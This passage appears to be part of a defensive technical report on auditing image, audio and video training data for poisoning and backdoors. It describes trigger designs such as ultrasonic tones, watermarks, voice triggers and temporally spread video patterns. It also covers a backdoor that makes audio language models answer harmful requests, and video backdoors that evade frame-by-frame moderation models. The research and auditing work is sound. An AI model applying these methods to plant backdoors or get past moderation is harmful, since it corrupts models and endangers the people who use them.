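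*TextRich* (2026) tested detectors on real and GPT-Image-2-generated images containing text, such as posters and screenshots. The best detector, NPR, caught almost none of the generated images after JPEG compression. The generated images were originally PNG files, while some of the real ones were JPEGs, so NPR may have been responding partly to the file format.

An image's file format can also make a detector look more robust than it is. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports that compressing the images seemed to improve one detector's performance, because the real images in GenImage were already JPEGs. Saving all the images in the same format before compressing them halved this apparent gain.

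*BIAS-ID* (2026) found that compression and resizing shift some detectors' scores for both real and generated images. A developer who filters training data with such a detector might remove photographs from one website and keep generated images from another because the sites save files differently. Developers should measure a detector's false positive rate on trusted photographs from each major source before using it as a filter.

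### Comparing a synthetic batch with a reference set

When every image in a batch is meant to be synthetic, it is more useful to compare the batch with a reference set, such as photographs of the same subjects or an earlier batch that the auditor trusts. Detecting synthetic images doesn't help here, because even a perfect detector would flag the whole batch. Using descriptions of the reference photographs as prompts keeps the subjects similar, and saving both sets in the same size and format removes differences unrelated to the generator.

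FID, which Pan and colleagues used, is one form of the Fréchet distance. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the two sets' average feature lists and Σ₁ and Σ₂ their covariance matrices, the distance is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)),

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With only one feature, this becomes (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², where m is the average and s the standard deviation. MOSS-Image's developers calculated the distance from 50,000 generated images, using six sets of features.

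A simple measure of diversity is the average distance between all pairs of images in a set:

D = [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here n is the number of images, and the sum covers each pair once. Suppose the only feature is how warm an image's colours are, on a scale from 0 to 10, and each set has four images.

| Set | Warmth of the pictures | Fréchet distance from the reference | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
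| Reference | 1, 1, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.67 |
| Batch A | 5, 5, 7, 7 | 10 | 1.33 |
| Batch B | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4 | 0 |

Batch A has an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, compared with 3 and 2 for the reference. The colour cast contributes 9 to its Fréchet distance from the reference, and the narrower range contributes 1. An auditor who looked only at this distance would prefer Batch B, which is closer to the reference even though its pictures are all equally warm.

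High diversity can also be misleading. A batch with values of 0, 0, 6 and 6 has a diversity of 4, more than the reference, although it contains only two kinds of picture. A search for near-duplicates would catch this. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* describes keeping only the best image when several had features with a similarity above 0.99.

A full comparison needs several measurements, since one number can hide the cause of a difference:

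- **Colour:** the auditor can compare brightness, saturation and the share of pixels near each hue. This would detect the muted or concentrated palettes that *CoDA* found in generated images.
- **Frequency spectrum:** averaging the residuals of each set separately shows which peaks only the synthetic batch has. Their spacing may point to a decoder, because LongCat-Image's enlarges by a factor of 8 and HunyuanImage 3.0's by 16.
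- **Diversity:** Chen and colleagues measure the variety of faces, artistic styles, layouts and photographic tones separately, using 800 prompts for each.
- **Features:** the Fréchet distance can detect shifts in content or style that the simpler measurements miss, but its value depends on the encoder.

Two random halves of the reference set won't match exactly either, so the auditor should measure the difference between them first. These checks work before training and need no captions once the images exist. But they describe the whole batch and seldom identify individual bad images, so the remedy is usually to correct the colours, vary the prompts or mix in other sources. A small trigger can also leave these averages almost unchanged, as happened with FID in tests by Pan and colleagues.

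### Whether a student model inherits the look

The evidence that a model trained on one generator's pictures copies their look is indirect. Meituan's observation of a "plastic" texture comes closest, but it concerns generated images in general. Meituan also deliberately had LongCat-Image inherit the consistent style of hand-picked synthetic images, which helped the model learn quickly what people prefer. In experiments by Jang and colleagues, logos passed from one model's output to the next model, but those were deliberate marks. Nobody seems to have published a controlled measurement of a student model inheriting a named generator's colour cast.

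*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) includes a test that could show whether a model picks up a generator's palette from its pictures. It used prompts that name an object but no colour, such as "A dress", and measured the share of pixels in the resulting images whose hue was within 20° of a chosen colour. The student models had trained on numbers, so the results don't show whether generated images pass on a palette. To find out, a developer could fine-tune one copy of a model on a generator's pictures and another on photographs with the same captions, then compare the dresses the two copies produce. If only the first copy shifted toward the generator's palette, the generated pictures would be the likely cause.

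### Model collapse

Repeatedly training models on generated images could strengthen style artefacts as well as pass them on. For *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023), Alemohammad and colleagues trained a series of face generators, each on the previous one's output. Faint cross-hatched artefacts, possibly a fingerprint of the network's design, grew stronger with each generation. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues found a similar decline, known as model collapse, in language models, which lost rare content first.

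Sampling is part of the cause. Suppose a model learns only the average and variance of one feature from 100 pictures, and each later model learns from 100 pictures made by the model before it. A small sample tends to miss the extremes, so the expected variance falls by 1% each generation. After 100 generations, about 37% of it remains. If half of every training set is fresh photographs instead, the variance settles at about 99% of its original value. Real generators also narrow their output in other ways, such as preference tuning, so their diversity could fall faster.

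Critics replied that the early experiments were unrealistic because each model's output replaced the earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. In a simple mathematical model, this kept the error below a fixed limit however many generations followed. In experiments with text, molecules and pictures of faces, it prevented or slowed the decline.

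Synthetic data can do harm even when real data is kept in the training set. In a theoretical analysis, *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a small fixed share of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Meituan's experience with a small fraction of generated images is consistent with this, although the company described a single model, not a chain of them. An auditor can't diagnose collapse from one batch. If a supplier retrains its generator on its own output, the auditor should compare each new batch with the same original photographs, because a steady decline could look like a series of harmless changes if each batch is compared only with the previous one.

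## Audio triggers that listeners cannot hear

Checking even a modest speech dataset by ear is slow. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks*, Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used 85,511 training clips from Speech Commands, a standard collection of spoken words. Each clip lasts about a second, so playing them all once takes about 24 hours. A listener would also miss many triggers because they are inaudible or sound like a normal part of the recording.

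### Triggers that sound ordinary

A loud sound can mask a quieter one of similar pitch at about the same time, so an attacker can hide a trigger in speech. The PBSM (pitch boosting and sound masking) attack raises the pitch of a recording and hides a short sound in it. Other attacks use frequencies above about 20 kHz, the upper limit of human hearing.

Some triggers add no separate sound. Every room has its own pattern of echoes, and a program can apply one room's echoes to any recording. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an attack that uses such echoes as the trigger and another that uses an emotional tone of voice. At a high poison rate of 20%, the attacks succeeded 97.9% and 100% of the time, respectively.

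Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in the Noise*, attacked audio language models, which take speech as input and reply in text. When a recording had a particular speed or emotion, the poisoned models answered harmful requests they should have refused. These triggers worked more than 95% of the time when 3% of the training data was poisoned. Volume had little effect as a trigger.

Lin and colleagues also found that poisoning barely changed the training loss, which they treat as evidence that the attack is hard to detect. But they compared the average loss of whole training runs, which a few poisoned examples hardly affect. A detector such as Telltale, which follows the loss on each example separately, might still find the poisoned ones.

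### Ultrasonic tones and resampling

A digital recording stores a fixed number of measurements per second, called the sampling rate, and can hold only frequencies below half that rate. At 16 kHz, a common rate for speech, the limit is 8 kHz. Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021) used a 21 kHz tone as a trigger in *Can You Hear It?*, so they first had to convert the Speech Commands clips from 16 kHz to 44.1 kHz.

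With 200 poisoned clips, the attack nearly always succeeded on two of the three networks, even when the tone lasted only a fiftieth of a second. Playing the tone through a loudspeaker also activated the backdoor in a phone app.

Resampling the training data to 16 kHz removes this trigger if the program first filters out everything above 8 kHz, as standard tools do. Without that filter, the 21 kHz tone reappears at 21 − 16 = 5 kHz, where a model can learn it. Proper resampling still leaves the attacker's false labels in the dataset, but without a trigger they are ordinary labelling errors.

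### A watermark as the trigger

*Bloodroot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a trigger that resampling is unlikely to remove. The trigger is a watermark made with AudioSeal, a program that marks speech to help people detect cloned voices. Developers design such watermarks to be inaudible and to survive compression, resampling and added noise, which also makes them suitable as triggers.

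If x is a clip and G(x) the watermark that AudioSeal generates for it, the poisoned clip is

x̃ = x + αG(x).

Chen and colleagues set α to 5, which makes the watermark five times as strong as AudioSeal's normal output, or about 14 decibels louder. The watermark may therefore be audible, although AudioSeal's usually isn't. In a second version, Bloodroot-FT, they fine-tuned the watermark generator to keep the clip closer to the original.

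They tested both versions on recordings of people, with a poison rate of 1%. In one task, a classifier recognised spoken words, and the attacker relabelled the watermarked clips as "left". In the other, it identified the speaker, and the attacker relabelled the clips as one particular person. Across four datasets and two types of classifier, the attacks succeeded 89.6% to 99.4% of the time, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. In a test with ten words, a poison rate of 0.5% gave about 50% success.

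The table compares the watermark with three older triggers on the ten-word task. JingleBack changes the style of the sound, including its pitch. PESQ is a computed estimate of how listeners would rate the altered clip against the original, on a scale from about 1 (bad) to 4.5 (no audible difference).

| Trigger | PESQ | Attack success | Attack success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBSM | 1.11 | 92.6% | 9.5% |
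| JingleBack | 1.41 | 90.5% | 5.1% |
| Ultrasonic | 2.50 | 97.3% | 1.3% |
| Bloodroot | 3.00 | 95.1% | 44.6% |
| Bloodroot-FT | 3.32 | 93.9% | 53.5% |

A PESQ of 3.32 doesn't show that the watermark is inaudible, and Chen and colleagues report no listening test. But PESQ compares a recording with its original, which an auditor doesn't have. A recording with a raised pitch scores poorly yet may just sound like a different speaker, so the older triggers may be harder to notice than their scores suggest. The ultrasonic trigger's score is odd because PESQ works on audio sampled at 16 kHz or less, which can't contain an ultrasonic tone. The trigger in this test probably left some trace at audible frequencies.

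The filter removed frequencies above 3.8 kHz, which is much more than resampling to 16 kHz removes. It was applied to the triggered clips at the time of use, not to the training data. If a trainer filtered both, the model could learn whatever remained of the watermark below 3.8 kHz, and the attack might succeed more often than the table shows. After pruning, which removes the least important parts of the trained network, the watermark attack succeeded around 70% of the time.

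An auditor might find these poisoned clips without hearing the watermark. The smaller speaker dataset has 125 people, so 1% of its clips is 1.25 times the average number per person. Relabelling that many as one person would more than double that person's clips, and over half would be in other people's voices. Counting the clips per person or running an existing speaker-recognition model could reveal this.

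An auditor could also run AudioSeal's own detector on the data before any training, though Chen and colleagues didn't try this. As with LightShed, this depends on knowing which program the attacker used, and the detector might miss the fine-tuned version. Honest suppliers of generated speech may also watermark everything they produce, so the auditor should look for a watermark that is concentrated in one label.

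### What ordinary preprocessing stops

*Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) tested everyday sounds as triggers against Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. The trigger came before the speech, so software that keeps only the parts of a recording containing speech could remove it, though it would miss a trigger that overlaps the words.

| Preprocessing | Triggers it should stop | Triggers it can leave |
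|---|---|---|
| Resampling to 16 kHz | Tones above 8 kHz | Audible tones, watermarks, room echoes, speaking style |
| Equalising the volume of clips | Changes in overall volume | Nearly everything else |
| Keeping only speech | Sounds before or after the words | Sounds that overlap the words |
| Removing everything above 3.8 kHz | High tones | About half of the watermark's effect |

These steps take little compute and work before training, but they don't identify poisoned clips. An auditor who resamples a dataset should keep the original files and check them for energy above 8 kHz, because a narrow tone there would be evidence of tampering, and resampling removes it.

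### Detectors for models already in use

STEP and SpeechGuard both check the recordings that people submit to a finished model. They can block or correct a triggered input, but neither cleans a dataset.

STEP relies on two ways in which triggers differ from speech. Some triggers are so strong that the model gives the attacker's answer even when another voice partly drowns out the speaker. Others are fragile, and a small change in the sound makes the model return to the correct answer. For each recording, STEP takes these steps:

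1. It makes 11 versions with changes that should preserve the meaning and the voice, such as added noise, different echoes or a slightly different speed, and records which ones change the model's answer.
2. It mixes the recording with other people's speech at three strengths, five times each, and records how often the answer changes.
3. Two anomaly detectors, trained only on clean recordings, score these two sets of results.
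4. It combines the scores and flags the recording if the total exceeds a threshold.

If s₁ and s₂ are the two scores, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, the total is

s = (1 − β)s₁ + βs₂.

The weight β favours whichever score varies less on clean recordings. STEP needs only the model's final answers, not its confidence or internal features.

Wang and colleagues tested the detector STEP against seven attacks on a model that identifies 251 speakers from audiobook recordings. On average, STEP ranked a random triggered recording as more suspicious than a random clean one 97.92% of the time. At the threshold where its two error rates are equal, it missed 4.54% of triggered recordings and wrongly flagged the same share of clean ones. At those rates, if one input in 10,000 contained a trigger, only about one flag in 480 would be correct.

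Both kinds of change were necessary. Mixing in other speech worked almost perfectly against added sounds, but its ranking scores for room echoes and emotional speech were only 58.1% and 56.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The small changes raised these scores to 94.0% and 94.4% but did less well on a simple tone, at 89.5%. TeCo, a detector designed for images, relies on triggered inputs being unusually stable under such changes. It averaged 22.8%, far worse than guessing, which supports the idea that many audio triggers are fragile.

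The team also played triggered recordings through a loudspeaker in a meeting room and captured them with three phones. STEP detected every one that activated the backdoor. But all 180 recordings contained triggers, so the test doesn't show how many clean recordings STEP would flag under the same conditions.

An auditor could in principle train a trial model on a suspect dataset and then run STEP on the training clips. This use of STEP would need separate testing, because a model that has memorised its training clips may respond differently to changes in them than to changes in new speech.

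SpeechGuard also tries to repair the input. Xin and Lv (2026), in *SpeechGuard*, describe a system that they first presented at a 2024 conference:

1. It mixes the incoming clip with other clips, each at a tenth of the incoming clip's power.
2. It measures the average entropy of the model's predictions. Low entropy means that the model keeps giving the same answer with high confidence, so SpeechGuard flags the clip.
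3. It divides a flagged clip into small units of time and frequency. An autoencoder predicts which of them contain speech, and SpeechGuard silences the others.
4. It gives the cleaned clip to the model.

In tests on recorded words and digits, SpeechGuard missed between 0% and 10% of triggered clips when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 5% of clean clips. When the threshold was set to wrongly flag 1%, it missed up to 16.1%. Repairing the clips cut attack success rates from at least 97.9% to at most 9.4%. The model then correctly recognised between 61% and 95% of the repaired clips, and did worst when the trigger was random noise, which overlaps the speech.

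The repair results are probably optimistic. Xin and Lv trained the autoencoder on triggered clips paired with their clean versions, which a defender is unlikely to have. Their "ultrasonic" trigger was a 6 kHz tone, which people can hear and resampling to 16 kHz doesn't remove, so the results don't show how SpeechGuard handles an inaudible tone.

### Removing poisoned clips from a speech dataset

The filter that Thebaud and colleagues developed does clean a dataset before the intended model trains on it. It uses DINO, a method for training an encoder without labels, so false labels can't influence the features:

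1. Train a DINO encoder on the suspect clips.
2. Divide the clips into 1,000 clusters with similar features.
3. Find the most common label in each cluster and discard every clip with a different label.
4. Use the remaining clips to find features that separate the labels better, then cluster and filter the original dataset again.

This method trains an encoder on the suspect data, so it isn't strictly a pre-training audit. But the encoder doesn't learn the attacker's false labels, unlike the trial model that spectral signatures and activation clustering need.

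The team added a quiet clap to recordings of various words and labelled them "left". The table shows the results after each filter.

| Filter | Poisoned clips removed | Clean clips removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 99.75% |
| Activation clustering | 4.2% | 24.4% | 99.3% |
| Spectral signatures | 70.3% | 43.3% | 99.5% |
| DINO filter | 99.7% | 5.5% | 0.25% |

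The test was unfavourable to the two older methods, which are designed for classes where poison is the minority. The attacker added about 5,400 poisoned clips to a class with about 3,600 genuine recordings of "left", so poison made up 60% of the class.

A loud trigger can be harder for the DINO filter to find than a faint one. If a quiet clap barely changes the encoder's output, a poisoned recording of "house" will be close to other recordings of "house", and its label, "left", will stand out even if the filter can't detect the clap. When the team raised the clap from 10% to 50% of its original volume, the filter removed only 0.02% of the poisoned clips, and the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time. This is probably because the clips with loud claps formed their own clusters, where "left" was the most common label.

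The filter should also miss clean-label poison, because it looks for labels that don't fit the speech. It removed 5.45% of the clips from an unpoisoned dataset. The team could reduce false alarms by filtering only the most suspicious class, but in one test the filter picked the wrong class and left all the poison in the data.

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv for filters that clean audio datasets before training found only the DINO filter. Telltale can also find poisoned speech, but only after a trial training run on the labelled data. Both teams tested their methods on recordings of people, so the false positive rates on generated speech are unknown. The DINO filter in particular could work poorly on a dataset that uses a few cloned voices, because its clusters might reflect voices instead of words.

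### A person's voice as the trigger

Generated speech can help an attacker plant a backdoor. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned speech-recognition models to write "I am hacked" whenever a particular person spoke, whatever the person said. They used two minutes of real recordings of an actor and 18 minutes of speech generated by a voice-cloning program. On new, real recordings of the actor, the attack on a medium-sized Whisper model succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% with the two minutes of real recordings alone. For four other actors, it succeeded between 49.9% and 67.7% of the time.

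Filtering can't remove this trigger without changing the voice. Krčo and colleagues tried a program that transcribes each recording and speaks the words again in another voice. This nearly eliminated the attack, but the success rate rose to between 52.6% and 90.5% when the attacker had prepared for this defence. Fine-tuning on clean speech was more effective for Whisper, leaving a success rate of at most 2.3%. It was less reliable for a Qwen audio language model, where fine-tuning on one clean dataset reduced the rate for one actor only from 50.9% to 45.7%.

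The attack assumes control over fine-tuning, whose first phase makes the model more sensitive to speakers' identities. For the fixed phrase, however, the attack succeeded about as often without that phase (84.9%) as with it (83.5%), so a poisoned dataset alone might be enough.

An auditor could easily detect the fixed phrase by transcribing the clips with a trusted model and comparing the output with the supplied transcripts. Another version of the attack only adds or removes a negation, such as changing "didn't" to "did". It succeeded 35% of the time and would be harder to detect, because speech-recognition models often get a word wrong even in clean recordings. The auditor could group the mismatches between transcripts by speaker and check whether changes in negation are unusually common for one voice.

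### Backdoors in acoustic foundation models

A clean dataset doesn't protect a developer who starts from a backdoored model. Acoustic foundation models are general-purpose encoders that developers adapt to tasks such as transcription and speaker recognition. Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, altered the weights of two of these models, HuBERT and WavLM, so that a sound like a siren or a barking dog made their features useless. The attacker doesn't alter the developer's training data, so an audit of that data wouldn't find the backdoor.

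After ordinary fine-tuning for transcription, the altered HuBERT model got 11.4% of words wrong on clean speech, the same as the original. With a siren in the recording, it got 98.4% wrong, compared with 14.4% for the original. The backdoor also worked when one loudspeaker played the speech and another played the siren. The altered model then got 82.7% of words wrong, compared with 24.8% for the original.

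Testing individual sounds may not reveal a backdoor triggered by a sequence of sounds. In one experiment, the trigger was a beep followed by a bark. The altered model got 81.9% of words wrong when the audio contained both sounds in that order, but no more than 14.9% when it contained either sound alone or both in the opposite order.

Yun and colleagues tried three defences. Removing parts of each recording didn't help. Pruning 60% of the network lowered the error rate with the siren to 37.3%, but doubled the error rate on clean speech to 23.4%. Fine-tuning the whole model for a long time on at least 80 hours of transcribed speech worked best and brought the error rate with the siren below 20%.

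If auditors examine a dataset with an existing encoder that has a backdoor, the encoder's features may be misleading for exactly the clips that contain the trigger. Comparing results from two encoders with different origins would reduce this risk.

### Protected music and voices

Musicians and speakers can add perturbations to their own recordings to make them useless for training. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes HarmonyCloak, which protects instrumental music by finding an inaudible change that brings a music generator's training loss close to zero. Since training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, the generator then learns little about the music's structure or style. HiddenSpeaker uses a similar method to stop speaker-verification systems from learning a person's voice.

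These perturbations resemble the "unlearnable" images that Yu and colleagues tried to detect. An unusually low loss may again be a sign, but a weak one, because simple or repetitive music is also easy to predict. Auditors who can run the protection program could instead follow LightShed's approach. Two arXiv searches found no detector for protected music, though they didn't cover work published elsewhere.

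As with images, owners' marks in training data may pass into generated music. *Hidden Echoes Survive Training in Audio To Audio Generative Instrument Models* (2024) reports that echoes hidden in recordings survive the training of models that generate instrument sounds.

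## Video triggers spread across frames

A video is a sequence of pictures, so an attacker can put an image trigger in every frame, and an auditor can check each frame as a picture. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, describe the first backdoor attack on video models. They put a small patch in the corner of each frame of some clips and left the labels correct. In a class with 30 poisoned clips and 71 clean ones, the spectral signatures defence removed 28 or 29 of the poisoned clips, depending on the version of the attack. They don't report how many clean clips it removed. Later attacks used the order of frames, which a single picture lacks.

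### A trigger that no single frame contains

Suppose a trigger changes a pixel's brightness by 0, +2, 0 and −2 in four successive frames, on a scale from 0 to 255, and then repeats. No frame changes enough for a person to notice, and the pixel's average brightness stays the same. But a network that processes several frames together can learn to detect the repeating pattern.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition*, made triggers of this kind with a Fourier transform that covers time as well as the height and width of the picture. The attack adds the same amount δ to the strengths of a few chosen wave patterns bₙ, which turns a clip v into

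v′ = v + δ Σ bₙ,

where the sum covers only the chosen patterns. Each pattern extends through the whole clip, so the change does too. The quality scores that Li and colleagues report imply a typical change of about 2 brightness levels, even in the most heavily altered part of the picture. The frequency numbers in the paper run higher than a clip of 32 frames allows, so it is unclear exactly how the trigger varied over time.

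The attack was tested on three video datasets, using 32 frames from each clip. In each class, 20% of the training clips were altered, and all the altered clips were relabelled as one target class. The table gives the range of results across four networks.

| Collection | Content | Attack success | Loss of ordinary accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 13,320 clips of 101 actions | 96.9–99.4% | 0.3–7.5 |
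| HMDB-51 | 7,000 clips of 51 actions | 85.0–99.6% | 0.6–7.6 |
| Greek Sign Language | 50 of the collection's 310 signs | 99.5–100% | 1.6–5.7 |

If the 101 classes in UCF-101 were equally large, a 20% poison rate would give the target class 20 poisoned clips for each genuine one. Counting the clips in each class could reveal this, as with the relabelled speakers. At a 5% poison rate, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on two of the networks. At 1%, where poisoned clips would still make up about half of the target class, it worked well on only one network, with a success rate of around 80%.

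### How image defences performed on video

Li and colleagues trained one network, SlowFast, on poisoned copies of UCF-101 and then ran nine defences on it. They compared their trigger with five image triggers, including BadNets and WaNet, each repeated in every frame.

| Defence | What the figure measures | Trigger spread over time | Triggers repeated in every frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Anomaly score of the target class | 0.1 | 3.4–269.2 |
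| PT-RED | Anomaly score of the target class | 1.6 | 2.3–23.5 |
| TABOR | Anomaly score of the target class | 0.2 | 1.9–120.6 |
| STRIP | Triggered inputs caught | 25.7% | 24.5–98.8% |
| Activation clustering | Poisoned training clips caught | 0% | 0–34.9% |
| DBD | Attack success afterwards | 97.3% | 50.1–99.9% |
| NAD | Attack success afterwards | 86.1% | 1.2–99.9% |
| Fine-pruning | Attack success afterwards | 86.8% | 8.0–96.8% |
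| Neural Cleanse, repair version | Attack success afterwards | 97.9% | 0.7–84.9% |

The clearest difference is in the first three rows. These defences examine a finished model and search each class for a small change that makes the model choose that class. They flag a class as suspicious if it scores above 2. The spread trigger scored below 2 with all three defences, while the repeated triggers scored above 2 in 14 of 15 tests.

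The other results provide less evidence about timing. STRIP mixes each input with clean ones, as SpeechGuard does with sound. At a false positive rate of 15%, STRIP caught about a quarter of the inputs with the spread trigger, but it did no better on two faint triggers repeated in every frame. The last four defences try to prevent or remove the backdoor, and several repeated triggers survived them too. To save computing time, Li and colleagues also simplified DBD, which changes how a model trains, so their result may understate how well the full method works.

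Activation clustering was the only one of the nine defences that looked for poisoned training clips, and it needed a network already trained on them. It detected no poisoned clips with the spread trigger or with three of the five repeated triggers. The method treats the smaller of two clusters as poison, which makes little sense when about 95% of the class is poisoned. Spectral signatures had done much better in the 2020 test, where 30% of the class was poisoned. That test also used a conspicuous patch and a different detector, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to the poison rate.

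### Blur, lag and the cost of reconstructing a trigger

Some video triggers look like ordinary technical faults. *Look, Listen, and Attack* (Hammoud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used frame lag, motion blur and compression glitches as triggers, with false labels and a poison rate of 10%. On three collections of recorded video, the attacks succeeded 97.2% to 99.9% of the time.

Activation clustering caught about 34% of the poisoned clips for each of three image triggers repeated in every frame. It caught none of the clips with frame lag or motion blur. In all five tests, it wrongly flagged 13% to 15% of the clean clips. STRIP couldn't distinguish clips with the natural-looking triggers from clean clips either. Pruning the network reduced its accuracy on clean clips to chance, but the attacks still worked.

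A generated clip may stutter or blur without any tampering, so an auditor can't treat one such fault as evidence of a backdoor. A fault that is much more common under one label would be more suspicious. An auditor could check for this without a trained model by measuring blur and repeated frames in every clip and comparing the results across labels.

Defences that reconstruct a trigger have a different problem. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, such a defence has to choose

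224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528

values. For a clip of 32 such frames, it has to choose 32 times as many, or 4,816,896. Hammoud and colleagues therefore left out three defences of this kind as too costly. Li and colleagues did run such searches, but only on 10 of the 101 classes in UCF-101, including the one they knew to be the target.

Checking fewer frames saves effort but can miss a trigger that appears only briefly. Hammoud and colleagues found that their attack worked better across a range of tests when the training clips had the trigger in one of 32 frames than when more frames were altered. A reviewer who opens four of the 32 frames at random has a one in eight chance of seeing the altered one.

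### Triggers in sound and picture

Hammoud and colleagues also attacked networks that recognise actions from both video and audio. They combined the video triggers with one of two audio triggers, a quiet tone or a band of noise. They tested early fusion, which feeds the features of both media into one classifier, and late fusion, which combines the scores of separate audio and video networks.

| Where the trigger is | Attack success with early fusion | Attack success with late fusion |
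|---|---|---|
| Sound or picture alone | 92.2–99.8% | 63.4–77.9% |
| Both | 99.8–100% | 99.3–100% |

Late fusion helps when one medium is clean, because the clean network still contributes a correct prediction. Hammoud and colleagues suggest it as a partial defence for a developer who outsources training of the network for one medium and trains the other in-house. But the attack still succeeded in most cases, and late fusion was usually less accurate on ordinary clips.

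Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect without using sound. They trained one network on the pictures and another on optical flow, a record of how things move between frames. Their patch worked on the picture network 68.5% of the time and on the motion network 15.2% of the time. When they averaged the two networks' outputs, it worked 54.7% of the time.

In the tests that combined sound and picture triggers, each trigger also worked alone, so an auditor who checked only one medium could still find half of the attack. Checking one medium would not work against a trigger that required both sound and picture.

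### Checks that keep the order of events

A detector can erase a video trigger while preprocessing the recording. Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Temporal Poisoning* with event cameras, which record each change in a pixel's brightness as a separate, timed event instead of taking whole frames. They moved the events in time without changing how many occurred at each pixel, and left the labels correct. If a detector first adds up the events at each pixel, clean and poisoned recordings become identical, so the detector cannot tell them apart. In five of six combinations of dataset and network, at least one version of the attack succeeded every time.

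Riaño and colleagues also built a detector that counts the events in each time step and needs no trained model. If a recording has 1,600 events spread evenly over 16 steps, each step has 100. One of the triggers packs all 1,600 into a single step, which is easy to see in the counts. The detector found the triggers they tested, but they designed it knowing what those triggers did, and it might miss a smaller change in timing. It can run before training, though they tested it on recordings and not on generated data.

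An auditor of ordinary video could look for the spread trigger by averaging the Fourier transforms of the clips in each class. The attack strengthens the same wave patterns in every poisoned clip, so the average should reveal them, much as averaging residuals reveals an image generator's fingerprint. Li and colleagues didn't try this. They argue that reconstructing their trigger from a finished model takes too much computation for anyone who doesn't know which frequencies they altered, but an auditor of a dataset has the poisoned clips. The method would work less well if few clips in a class were poisoned, and an auditor of synthetic video would need trusted clips from the same generator to rule out patterns that the generator itself produces.

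It might also help to train a trial model on the data and test it with changes at a range of frequencies. The backdoor responded to many frequencies that the attackers hadn't used in training, especially lower ones, so an auditor may not have to guess the right one. Li and colleagues leave open whether this makes the attack easier to detect.

### Harmful content spread over a generated clip

The attacks described so far make a classifier choose the wrong label. *BadVideo* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead attacks models that generate video from text. When the prompt contains a trigger, the model produces the requested scene and adds harmful content. One version splits an offensive word between earlier and later frames. In another, an object such as a background billboard gradually changes into something insulting, and in a third the mood of the scene becomes disturbing. The prompt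 doesn't mention these details, so the clip can still match it.

The poisoned training clips were synthetic. A language model rewrote captions, an image generator made the first and last frames, and a video generator filled in the rest. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, LaVie and Open-Sora, on 1,000 clips, 200 of them poisoned. People who watched the output found the intended harmful content in 79.5% to 93.5% of clips. On ordinary prompts, the models scored close to normally fine-tuned models on video quality and agreement with the text.

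Moderation systems often check frames individually. For example, OpenAI's Sora checked one frame per second, according to *BadVideo*. Wang and colleagues gave frames from the harmful clips to four models, first with ordinary instructions and then with a warning that harmful content might develop over time.

| Model | Harmful clips caught without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Moderation | 0% | 0% |
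| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 52% |

The first two are dedicated safety models, and their lists of hazards don't include content that changes over time. GPT-4o caught 2% of the clips when given one frame, 25% with eight and 52% with 16. It took 12.6 seconds per clip with 16 frames, so checking a million clips one after another would take about 146 days. Wang and colleagues report no false positive rate for this test, which makes the 52% hard to interpret. Newer models may do better.

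A model then checked the frames for anything the prompt hadn't requested. It flagged 18% of the 50 backdoored clips and 22% of the 50 clean ones. The check was useless because a short prompt never describes everything in a scene, so clean clips also contain unrequested objects. A caption filter for synthetic video would have the same problem.

Two attempts to neutralise the backdoor also failed. The attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time after the models were fine-tuned on clean clips. Randomly altering the prompts had little effect when the changes were small, and larger changes made the models lose the requested content.

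All of these tests examined a trained model or its output, and Wang and colleagues didn't run a filter on the training set. Frame-by-frame moderation would probably miss many of the poisoned training clips too, because they contained the same kinds of content as the output. A filter that compared clips with one another might do better, since the same word or the same kind of transition would recur in 200 of them.

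### Video for driving models and robots

Recent attacks target world models, which predict how a scene will develop, often in response to an action. *BadAction* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attacked a generator that lets a user steer the camera. After a particular sequence of four camera movements, the video froze and stopped responding to further commands in 91.0% of tests.

Two detectors designed for image generators, T2IShield and UFID, caught 50% and 18% of the triggered inputs to the trained model, respectively, at a nominal false positive rate of 5%. T2IShield caught at least 85.9% when the trigger was in the picture or text alone, but only 14% to 39% when the trigger combined two or three kinds of input. UFID caught 10% to 15% of inputs with these combined triggers.

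In this attack, 37.5% of the training clips froze partway through, so a program that compares neighbouring frames could find them before training. Wu and colleagues use such a comparison to score the attack, but they don't try it as a filter. Such a filter would also flag clips in which neither the camera nor the scene really moves. The attack also raised the model's Fréchet video distance (a version of FID for video) on ordinary inputs from 345.7 to 759.1, so a routine quality check might raise suspicion.

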